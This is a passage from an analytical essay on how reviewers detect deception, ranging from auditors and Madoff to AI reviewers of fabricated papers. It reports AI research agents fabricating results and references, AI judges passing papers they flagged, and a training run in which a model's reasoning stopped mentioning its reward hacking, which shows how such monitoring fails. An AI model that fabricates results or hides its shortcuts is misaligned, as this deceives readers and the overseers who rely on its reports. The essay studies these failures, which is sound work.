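An experimenter could distinguish the two theories by asking auditors for a private estimate of the chance of fraud as well as a verdict. An auditor who privately estimates 40% and still approves the accounts is probably afraid of the consequences of speaking up. If the private estimate has also fallen to 5%, motivated reasoning is the better explanation. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, private and public judgments matched, which favours motivated reasoning. Promising not to punish false alarms would help only if the auditor still sees a problem and is afraid to report it.

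### One instruction to experienced auditors

Hobson and colleagues tried to overcome this caution with a single instruction. They recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them current or retired partners or directors. Each auditor judged four excerpts in which a chief executive answered analysts' questions. The excerpts came from ten companies, and the researchers told every auditor that half of these were fraudulent, which was true. They dropped three judgments by auditors who already knew of problems at the company, leaving 121.

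Half of the auditors also read that people feel uncomfortable when they knowingly say something untrue, and that this discomfort can reveal deception. They then rated how uncomfortable each executive seemed. The instruction didn't explain what discomfort looks or sounds like.

| | Fraudulent companies judged correctly | Honest companies judged correctly | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 13 of 30 (43%) | 24 of 29 (83%) | 0.78 | 0.57 |
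| Instruction | 23 of 33 (70%) | 21 of 29 (72%) | 1.11 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain came from greater willingness to flag. The hit rate would have risen from 43% to 64% if the instruction had changed only the criterion, and to 49% if it had changed only d'.

Hobson and colleagues disagree with this reading. They point out that false alarms didn't rise significantly, but with only 29 honest companies, the rise from five to eight could be real and still not be significant. Their better evidence comes from individual sentences. The auditors marked any passage that seemed suspicious. At the fraudulent companies, the instructed auditors marked 32% of the sentences related to the fraud, and the uninstructed auditors marked 21%. Both groups marked about 15% of the remaining sentences, so d' for sentences was about 0.6 with the instruction and 0.2 without it. The instruction may therefore have helped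 auditors locate a fraud as well as making them more willing to call a company fraudulent.

With 31 people, the estimates are rough. If the judgments were independent, the change in c would be about twice its standard error, and the change in d' would be smaller than its standard error. The researchers also chose eight of the ten companies because voice analysis had already shown large differences in discomfort between the fraudulent and honest ones, so the cue they recommended was likely to work for these companies and may be less useful for ordinary ones. The instruction didn't help audit students, who detected 47% of the frauds with it and 50% without it.

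### More testing in the wrong place

An auditor can also act on a concern and still miss the fraud by doing more of the wrong work. Goizueta Business School describes a 2011 experiment by Jacqueline Hammersley, Karla Johnstone and Kathryn Kadous, in which 54 audit seniors planned tests of a company's sales. The case contained clues to a fraud modelled on a real one. The company had pushed too many goods onto a few distributors and recorded sales before delivering them.

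Some of the seniors learned that the company had a serious weakness in its controls over recording revenue. They rated the fraud risk higher and made more changes to the audit plan than the seniors who didn't know about the weakness, but their plans were worse. Most of their changes only enlarged samples, and few targeted particular transactions.

Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 sales are false. A random sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including one, and doubling the sample raises the chance only to 18%. An auditor who instead examines the largest year-end sales to distributors has a much better chance of finding one. Even then, the auditor has to ask whether the goods left the warehouse, because the invoice may look normal.

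The weakness used in the experiment was unrelated to the planted fraud, so it may have diverted attention, as management's remark did in Luippold's study. The seniors also worked alone, whereas in practice they could have taken their concerns to a manager. The experiment doesn't explain why their plans got worse. Incentives are not an obvious cause, because the seniors were willing to do more work, but they may not have known which work would help.

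### Fabricated papers before AI reviewers

AI reviewers can also raise a concern without acting on it. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, October 2025) used GPT-5 to write machine learning papers that reported experiments nobody had run. Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers under a standard rubric. The panel accepted a paper if its average overall score reached a threshold.

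The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. A threshold of 7 came closest to matching the conference's 32% acceptance rate. Above a more lenient threshold of 6.67, a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance. GPT-5 read the written reviews and recorded whether they raised an integrity concern.

| What the fabricated papers emphasised | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | o3 raised a concern | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Any of the three |
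|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large gains | 67% | 82% | 38% | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Favourable comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% | 5% | 2% | 35% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 29% | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 28% | 6% | 1% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 26% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
| All of these | 52% | 69% | 51% | 6% | 8% | 52% |

The study's headline figure of 82% is the highest rate at the lenient threshold. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that it is also based on the verdicts of AI reviewers, not on conference decisions.

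The study did not include genuine papers with equally impressive results and presentation. The 67% acceptance rate for fabricated papers would show some ability to tell them apart if the panel would accept 95% of such genuine papers, but none if it would accept 67% of those too. The 32% rate for ordinary submissions can't serve as the comparison because many of those are weak papers. The reviewers also had only the text and couldn't run anything, so some of the fabrications may have been impossible for them to detect.

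### Concerns that didn't lower the score

Jiang and colleagues call it a concern-acceptance conflict when a review names an integrity problem and still gives a passing score. They report conflict rates of up to 100% for o4-mini, but that model rarely raised concerns at all. The published percentages fit 85 to 88 papers for each row of the table above, which makes it possible to estimate the counts across all six groups:

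| Reviewer | Reviews that raised a concern | Of these, reviews with a passing score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 179 | 61 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 27 | 22 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 11 (50%) |

Each of o4-mini's 100% rates is based on two to five papers. o3 raised most of the concerns, and it gave a failing score in about two thirds of the reviews where it raised one.

These counts don't show whether o3's concerns affected its scores, because Jiang and colleagues don't give its pass rate for papers about which it raised no concern. If that rate was 60%, compared with 34% for the papers it raised concerns about, the concerns mattered a good deal. If it was also 34%, they made no difference.

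Brown and colleagues' agentic judges also found the right facts and then gave the wrong verdict, but an outsider had suggested that verdict to them in a note, whereas nobody had told the *BadScientist* reviewers to pass the papers.

### What an added integrity check changed

Jiang and colleagues then added an integrity check, in which each model had to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and quote its evidence. At least one model raised a concern about 86% of papers, up from 57%, but the acceptance rate at the threshold of 7 also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the check made the reviewers more aware of problems without making them stricter.

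However, these rates seem to cover a mixed set of 50 fabricated and 50 genuine papers. Some of them, such as the 37% acceptance rate at the lenient threshold before the check, are impossible with 50 papers but possible with 100. The published figures don't show how many of the 16 extra acceptances were fabricated papers. All 16 could have been genuine, which would make the check a success, or all could have been fabricated.

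Genuine papers also drew warnings. With the check, o3 raised concerns about 84 of the 100 papers, so at least 34 of those 84 must have been genuine.

The models' formal labels allow a fairer test because the study reports them separately for the two kinds of paper. The study also included a version in which the models only looked for fabrication and wrote no review. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with the usual correction for rates of zero.

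| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 1.03 | −0.39 |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 1.06 | −1.52 |
| o4-mini, review with check | 0% | 8.0% | −0.92 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| GPT-4.1, review with check | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 0.47 | 0.94 |

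Jiang and colleagues' description of detection as barely better than chance is fair for o4-mini and GPT-4.1, but not for o3, which had a d' of about 1 on both tasks, close to that of Hobson's instructed auditors. o3's accuracy fell from 67% to 57% when it only had to look for fabrication, because it flagged nearly everything. With a neutral criterion, a d' of 1.06 would give an accuracy of 70%.

o3 may not have been detecting fabrication, though. GPT-5 wrote all of the fabricated papers, while the genuine ones were conference submissions, so o3 could have been responding to signs of machine writing. Honest papers written by GPT-5 would have tested this.

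### Newer models and the weight of a defect

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on newer models. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (November 2026) still cites the original result.

The closest newer test is a single task in the benchmark set *Act As a Real Researcher* (June 2026). The reviewer received a manuscript with its data, and the data contained an obvious sign of fabrication. Of all the combinations of model and software tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed it. The other systems did not detect the problem, so the result is little evidence of what they would have done if they had.

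Other recent studies, none involving deception, examine what judges do with defects they notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a 2026 frontier model that gave 4 out of 5 to a software library containing passwords and code that silently discarded every error. The model praised the error handling as "defensive". This is worse than a concern-acceptance conflict because the review gives its reader no warning.

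Wahi tried to make the judge's ratings of 54 software projects match reference scores. Adding rules that capped the score for known kinds of defect didn't help, and exact agreement fell from 46% to 43% over four rounds of changes to the instructions. It rose to 52% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. A model writes its answer in order, so a score that comes first can't be based on reasoning that comes after it. However, the improvement from 46% to 52% amounts to three projects, and another model had supplied most of the reference scores.

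Writing the reasons first doesn't completely solve the problem. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote their reasons before marking pupils' answers to maths exams, and Gemini 3 Pro still differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 29% of the answers. A second human marker never differed by that much in a sample of 50. The most common problem in Gemini's large disagreements was that it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow.

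*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found something similar when models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. With worked examples in the prompt, the judges overlooked fewer omissions but treated more of them as less serious than clinicians did. The changes moved the judges' thresholds without improving their ability to rank complete answers above incomplete ones.

Some AI reviewers give rejected and accepted papers nearly the same average score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, human referees gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. Two older open models, given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. When one of these models acted as editor, with both the manuscript and the written reviews, its decisions matched a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average score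 of at least 6, so the written criticisms apparently didn't affect its decisions.

### What takes the place of incentives in a model

Training could make a model similarly cautious, even though it has no client to lose and no supervisor to annoy. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters dislike accusations they can't confirm, a model would learn to voice doubts mildly and score the document generously. This would reproduce the outcome effect among audit supervisors, because a reasonable suspicion would earn a low rating if nobody verified it. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

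The content of the training text could also matter. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that more than 85% of published results are positive, and hypothesizes that a reviewer trained on them may have a poor sense of what failure looks like. It proposes training on records of failed research.

A simpler explanation for the *BadScientist* result is the review form. The models scored qualities such as methodology, significance and clarity, and the panel's decision used only the overall score. The form had no instructions on how a suspicion of fabrication should affect that score, so a reviewer could rate the paper as though its results were real and mention the suspicion in the comments, much as a referee might write "excellent if true". The added check called for a label and evidence but didn't change the scoring rubric.

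A researcher could test this by giving the same models the same papers with two forms, one of which states that a serious integrity concern requires a failing score. If the conflict disappears with that form, the original form was largely to blame. But the conflict might remain, because *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, concludes that models don't reliably apply rubrics as decision rules and instead imitate typical scoring. The failure of Wahi's score caps also suggests that it might remain.

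### Tying the verdict to the flag

If a model doesn't reliably follow such a rule, the operator can apply it outside the model. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity flag be accepted only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag, and that a flag lead to further checks rather than count as an accusation. Wahi likewise lets a mechanical check overrule a model's approval, but never the reverse.

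The extra work for senior reviewers depends on the false alarm rate. The ICLR 2026 conference received 19,814 submissions. If nearly all were genuine and o3 wrongly flagged 45% of them, as it did in the review with an integrity check, senior reviewers would have to examine about 8,900 honest papers. GPT-4.1, when it only looked for fabrication, would send them about 2,400 honest papers but catch only a quarter of the fabricated ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that false flags could fall most heavily on authors who don't write in the usual academic style, such as people writing in a second language.

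Some of the correct flags would also give the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), small open models checked answers that relied on document clauses no longer in force. Qwen2.5-14B objected to 62% of the faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 33%. For a Gemma model, the figures were 76% and 24%. The exact numbers are uncertain, because a human checker agreed with the automatic scoring of reasons in only 35 of 50 cases. A senior reviewer who receives a flag with the wrong reason may investigate that reason, find nothing and clear the document.

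A rule that takes less human work would send people only the reviews whose comments and scores disagree. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a model to check whether a judge's explanation supports its score. In *BadScientist*, this rule would have selected roughly 60 of the 179 o3 reviews that raised concerns and skipped those that already gave a failing score.

The operator should probably not tell the model what a flag will trigger. A model that has learned to avoid unconfirmed accusations might flag less if told that a flag would block the paper, just as auditors hold back when a suspicion could have bad consequences. No rule of this kind can help when the reviewers notice nothing. None of Jiang's three models raised any integrity concern for 48% to 69% of the fabricated papers, depending on the group.

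## Judging a document without its underlying evidence

An author who invents a trial and describes it competently can produce the same manuscript that a real trial would have produced. A reviewer who reads only that manuscript cannot tell that the trial was invented, however skilled or suspicious they are.

Suppose 40 of 100 fabricated papers contain a giveaway in the text, and a referee flags 30 of those and none of the others. The hit rate is 30%, but only 10 of the 70 misses are failures of judgment. Perfect training would raise the hit rate to 40%. To catch any of the other 60, the referee needs the data, the code or a source other than the author.

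### One editor with and without the data

A researcher can find out how many misses are of each kind by giving the same reviewer more evidence and seeing how the verdicts change. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) came close to this. Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, researchers also supplied individual patient data, a spreadsheet with every measurement for each participant.

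| What Carlisle had | Trials | False data found | Judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Manuscript and patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

False data included copied figures, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if these problems seemed bad enough to force a retraction after publication. A zombie trial could result from lying or incompetence, so neither column is a count of deceptions.

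The gap between 2% and 44% exaggerates the effect of seeing the data, because Carlisle didn't choose at random which authors to ask for it. At first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious, 16 of the first 314. In early 2019 the journal began asking all authors from seven countries that submitted many papers.

Carlisle's figures for each country allow a fairer comparison. Among all trials from mainland China, South Korea, India, Japan and Egypt, with or without a spreadsheet, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 179 (7%) before the change and 44 of 115 (38%) after it. Neither the choice of country nor suspicion about a particular trial can explain that rise. If false data were equally common in both periods, the old procedure detected less than a fifth of the cases that the new one would have.

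Carlisle may also have become quicker to condemn trials. Carlisle's verdicts were opinions, and they took into account whether the same authors had submitted a zombie before. Carlisle asks whether this could have magnified a bias against trials from China and Egypt. Nobody measured the false alarm rate, and a large spreadsheet offers more chances to find a coincidental pattern. But at least one suspicion was right, since the trial's investigators explained that a medical student had made up the data.

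A manuscript typically gives each group's average and standard deviation for about five measurements taken before treatment, such as age and weight. The median spreadsheet of patient data had 4,559 cells. If a spreadsheet lists the same 50 patients twice, the averages don't change and the standard deviations fall by only half a percent, so the table in the paper looks normal. Anyone who sorts the spreadsheet by age will see the pairs. Carlisle ran a statistical test on the summaries, and 61 of the 73 trials with false data looked normal on it. A journal that requests data only when the summaries look odd will therefore miss most of the false data.

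In some trials, a referee could have spotted signs of false data from the text alone. One manuscript reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. In another, 21 of the 23 p values were wrong.

A reviewer who has the data can still miss the problem. Carlisle had one trial's spreadsheet from the start but didn't notice its repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants, with details such as age or height changed, and Carlisle discovered this only by looking at the three spreadsheets together. *Anaesthesia* didn't request another trial's spreadsheet until March 2019, the
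 month it published the paper, after Carlisle had edited it through five revisions. That spreadsheet contained many copied segments, and analysing it took more than 24 hours.

### Nobody called about Madoff's trades

Bernard Madoff told clients that he was investing their money in shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. H. David Kotz, inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified that the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 that should have raised doubts about whether Madoff was trading at all (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations but never verified the trades through an independent third party.

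The SEC could have settled the matter with one enquiry, by asking the Depository Trust Company (DTC), an independent clearing agency, for its records of the shares Madoff's firm held and comparing them with the trades he claimed. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number, but nobody called DTC. He had expected them to, and later told the inspector general's office that he had thought, "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over," according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

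The SEC's staff came close to an independent check several times:

| Inquiry | Outside source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| First examination of 2004–05 | NASD, the brokers' own regulator | Drafted a letter but didn't send it, because the data would take too long to review |
| Second examination of 2004–05 | An institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account showed no activity for the period, and didn't follow up |
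| Investigation begun in 2006 | NASD | Learned that Madoff had no options positions on the date in question, and took no further steps |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | Supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

The 1992 examiners made much the same mistake as Peregrine's auditors. They relied on supposedly independent evidence that the suspect himself had supplied.

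Missing evidence explains only part of the SEC's failure. Madoff's returns were implausibly steady, and he claimed to trade more options than the market could supply. Private firms that had no power to demand records saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Two of the replies the SEC received from outside parties also indicated that he wasn't trading. The staff who ignored those replies resemble the agentic judges that found the right facts and then deferred to a false note.

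An outside check would still have made the decision much easier. Investigators can argue about whether steady returns are suspicious, and Madoff could always offer a story about his strategy. He would have found it much harder to explain why the clearing agency, DTC, had no record of the shares. Kotz was writing with hindsight, but the claim that DTC's records would have exposed Madoff is fairly safe, because DTC can't have recorded trades that never happened.

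The failed reviews also helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest. A reviewer who can't check the underlying evidence therefore needs to say so, because other people will treat a pass as a sign that somebody checked it.

### References to papers that don't exist

Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a cited paper exists, but peer reviewers seem not to do it routinely. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, after three to five experts had reviewed each one. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, ran 4,841 of them through a tool that looks up references, and its staff checked what the tool flagged. They found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers.

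In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified fabricated citations by type. Two thirds were complete inventions, and about a quarter mixed real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title. Others included a working link to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked it and found a real paper might have looked no further. Reviewers can catch all of these by looking up each citation and checking that the authors, title, venue and link belong to the same work.

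Reviewers could have seen that two of the references were faulty without looking them up, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Reviewers who passed these either didn't read the reference list or didn't care about it.

Many of the 100 invented references may be AI errors that the authors never noticed. Language models often invent plausible references when they help to write a paper, and 49 of the 53 papers contained only one or two. Someone trying to deceive reviewers would be unlikely to leave in placeholder text. Ansari also traced one invented reference to an early version of another team's paper, so a model may have learned it there and repeated it. Ansari acknowledges that the study can't show what the authors intended.

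These results don't give a hit rate either, because GPTZero looked only at accepted papers. Reviewers missed the invented references in 53 papers, but they may have spotted others in papers that the conference then rejected.

Ansari recommends that conferences check every reference automatically when authors submit a paper. This would be inexpensive, but people would still have to examine the flags. If the 4,841 papers averaged 50 references each, they contained about 242,000 references. A tool that failed to find 1% of the real ones, perhaps because they were old or misspelled, would wrongly flag about 2,400, compared with the 100 fabricated references that GPTZero found.

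### Code and logs for AI reviewers

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer with only the text, like those that Jiang and colleagues tested, would have no way to tell if every ablation study in a paper were invented. (An ablation study removes one part of a system to see how much that part matters.)

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) is the most direct test of what more evidence adds. It used a language model to audit AI-generated research for four kinds of methodological fault. When the model had only the paper being audited, its hit rate and false alarm rate were both close to chance. Its accuracy rose significantly for all four faults when it also had the code and experiment logs.

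One of the faults was choosing which result to report after seeing them all. A paper that reports the best of 20 attempts can read exactly like one based on a single attempt, but a reviewer with the log can see all 20. A stronger model would have the same difficulty with the paper alone, so this finding should remain true for longer than most results about AI reviewers.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates research into the inner workings of AI models. In that study, agreement fell to an average of about 45% when the reviewing agent couldn't see or run the code. Evaluators found some problems, such as a paper never stating how it had selected its data, only when they tried to reproduce the work.

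For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. One AI reviewer scored each manuscript out of ten. A panel of the three agents then scored the papers with access to the code and logs as well. Finally, Zhang and colleagues inspected the files to check whether the reported numbers matched the experiments' output.

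| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers with results that didn't match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's, even though Claude Code's were about six times as likely to report results that didn't match the files. In reviews that included the code and logs, the two scored nearly the same. The manuscript-only reviewer also rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as an average human submission to the ICLR conference, while Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue.

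Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so the lower scores may come from a stricter panel rather than from the code and logs. The size of the drop also doesn't correspond to the amount of fabrication. Claude Code's average fell by as much as Kimi Code's, although Kimi Code had more than twice as many papers with mismatched results. Codex's average fell by 0.42 points with hardly any mismatches, perhaps because many of its experiments were too small.

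AI reviewers can also find discrepancies in papers by human scientists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One paper described 1,000 random repetitions of a test. GPT-5.2 read the code and reported that the code ran only 68 fixed repetitions, one for each brain region. The same review noted that the paper gave the number of predictors as nine but listed seven. Either discrepancy could be an honest mistake. A careful referee could have caught the missing predictors by reading the paper, but would have needed the code to catch the missing repetitions.

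*FactReview* (2026) runs a paper's code to test whether the results support its claims. It ranked first among the systems compared on five of seven measures across 300 papers, but that ranking doesn't show how many fabricated results it would catch. Searching the literature seems to help with the narrower problem of misrepresented citations, where Zubeldia and colleagues' agentic judge had its biggest advantage on astrophysics papers.

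Human referees would presumably benefit from code and data too, but rarely have time to use them. The human evaluators in *The Story is Not the Science* needed 2.2 hours per task on average, and Carlisle spent hours on some spreadsheets. AI reviewers may therefore have their biggest advantage over people in checks that people almost never do because of the time they take.

### When the author supplies the evidence

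The faults in these AI studies came mostly from carelessness, and the agents that wrote the papers weren't trying to fool a reviewer who would read their logs. A deliberate deceiver who knows the journal asks for logs can falsify them too.

Asking for more detail still helps, because thousands of invented values are harder to keep consistent than ten averages. Many of the false spreadsheets in Carlisle's sample contained crude copying, though a more careful forger could avoid that.

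Running a paper's code can reveal that the author reported numbers the code never produced. It can't reveal invented data, because working code will reproduce the published result from invented measurements. To catch invented data, a reviewer needs a record that the author doesn't control, such as the Depository Trust Company's records in the Madoff case. For example, a hospital might confirm that it treated the patients in a study. An agentic judge can look up a reference, but it usually can't contact the hospital unless the operator gives it a way.

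### Shortcuts missing from a model's reasoning

AI developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and a reviewer can read that reasoning for signs of cheating. This works only if the model mentions the cheating, and Google found that training can reduce how often it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

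According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.

A reviewer who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was improving. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The reviewer would have seen 89 mentioned at the start and 80 at the end, an apparent fall of 10%, while unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

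This run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other models. But in a comparable Google run, where the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the first run. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training could have removed the words without giving it that aim. Either way, a reviewer who wants to count the hacks has to inspect the solutions.

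## Reviewers who share the author's habits and one another's errors

A second reviewer can catch a deception that the first missed, but only if the two make different mistakes. Ten referees who read the same manuscript without its data will all pass an invented trial that reads like a real one.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of deceptive documents. Let r be the correlation between their scores, where a reviewer scores 1 for each document missed and 0 for each one caught. The reviewers miss exactly the same documents if r is 1, while an r of 0 means that one reviewer's miss gives no information about whether the other missed the same document.

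chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The m² is the overlap that independent reviewers would have by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For reviewers who each miss 40%:

| Error correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer prevents half as many misses as an independent one would, despite being just as skilled.

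Reviewers who share no habits can still make correlated errors, because some deceptions are harder for everyone to detect. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of crude forgeries and 70% of skilful ones, and half of all forgeries are skilful. Even if two reviewers judge each document independently, 25% of forgeries will get past both of them, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.38.

If a flag from either reviewer is enough, a second reviewer also adds false alarms. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 10% of sound documents will together wrongly flag 19%. A single reviewer could therefore have gained some of the extra hits by lowering the threshold for flagging a document.

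### Why averaging leaves a shared error in place

Averaging several scores removes random variation, but not an error that all the reviewers make. Jiang and colleagues, whose AI reviewers accepted many fabricated papers, relied on averaging and calculated a limit on how often a panel of M equally weighted reviewers would decide wrongly:

chance of a wrong decision ≤ exp(−Mγ² / [2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ])

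Here γ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the pass mark, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, and scores run from a to b. The limit shrinks exponentially with the number of reviewers.

This result assumes that the reviewers' random errors are independent. It also defines the correct decision as the one the panel's expected score would give. A panel could therefore be almost certain to reach the "correct" decision and still accept every fabricated paper.

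Averaging scores can make a wrong decision more likely when reviewers share an error. Suppose a fabricated paper deserves a 3, but its impressive results lead every AI reviewer to give it an 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is 7, a single reviewer accepts the paper 84% of the time. The average of three independent scores passes it 96% of the time, and the average of nine passes it 99.9%.

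Jiang and colleagues checked their calculation on 5,000 simulated papers, where using three reviewers instead of one cut the random variance to about a third. But they simulated the reviewers as independent, so the simulation can't show whether the real reviewers were.

In the real panel, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 added almost nothing to o3's integrity concerns, but shared errors were not the main reason. The two models flagged very few of the papers that reported very large gains. Even if their flags had been independent of o3's, they would have raised the panel's total on those papers only from 40% to 43%.

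### Auditors chosen by the companies they inspect

Human reviewers can share a bias because they depend on the same kind of client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative at about half of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements unannounced, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

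The engineers also repeated measurements at some of the other plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. Under the ordinary system, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%. If every violation the auditors reported was real, the published estimates imply that they reported 35% of violations under the ordinary system and 86% under the reformed one.

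The ordinary auditors strongly tended to understate pollution. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers reported 59%. The auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, compared with 19% for the engineers. A second auditor hired by the same plant would probably have reported similar results.

Many of these auditors seem not to have taken the measurements at all, since audits usually sold for less than the work cost. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports.

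The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from independence. The reform also added repeat measurements and raised the average fee from about 24,000 rupees to 45,000. Random assignment alone might have achieved much less, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor.

### Fraud brainstorming in audit teams

Auditors can also combine their different ideas by discussing them. A US standard requires audit teams to brainstorm about how a client might commit fraud. In *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* (2007), Tina Carpenter compared auditors' ideas before and after they met as a team. The teams produced fewer ideas overall but more good ones, including new ones that arose during the discussion.

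The teams also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had individually, especially when fraud was present. This suggests that discussion made them more suspicious and also helped them tell fraudulent companies from honest ones. But some of the gain may have come from considering the case a second time, and better ideas don't guarantee that an audit will find the fraud.

Discussion can also make reviewers' errors more alike. Landis, Jerris and Braswell (2008) warn in *Better Brainstorming* that when like-minded people talk, they often become more convinced of what they already believed. *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, a survey covering 179 audits, found that the quality of sessions varied considerably and that a team leader with well-known preconceptions can cancel the benefits of even a well-run session (NC State, 2010).

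A few sceptics can make a whole team more alert to fraud. In *Fraud Brainstorming Group Composition in Auditing*, groups with a sceptical minority considered more fraud ideas and rated the risk of fraud higher. The less sceptical members still gave high ratings when they later judged the risk on their own.

It would make sense for team members to write down their own ideas before hearing anyone else's. The most ambitious test of this, *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), reported on 2,614 auditors but has since been retracted, so it is not evidence either way.

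### Models that make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

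Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so r in the two-reviewer formula can't be calculated from it. Two studies from 2026 measure r by correlating whether each judge was right or wrong on each item. If two judges are both right only as often as their individual accuracies predict, r is zero.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

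effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

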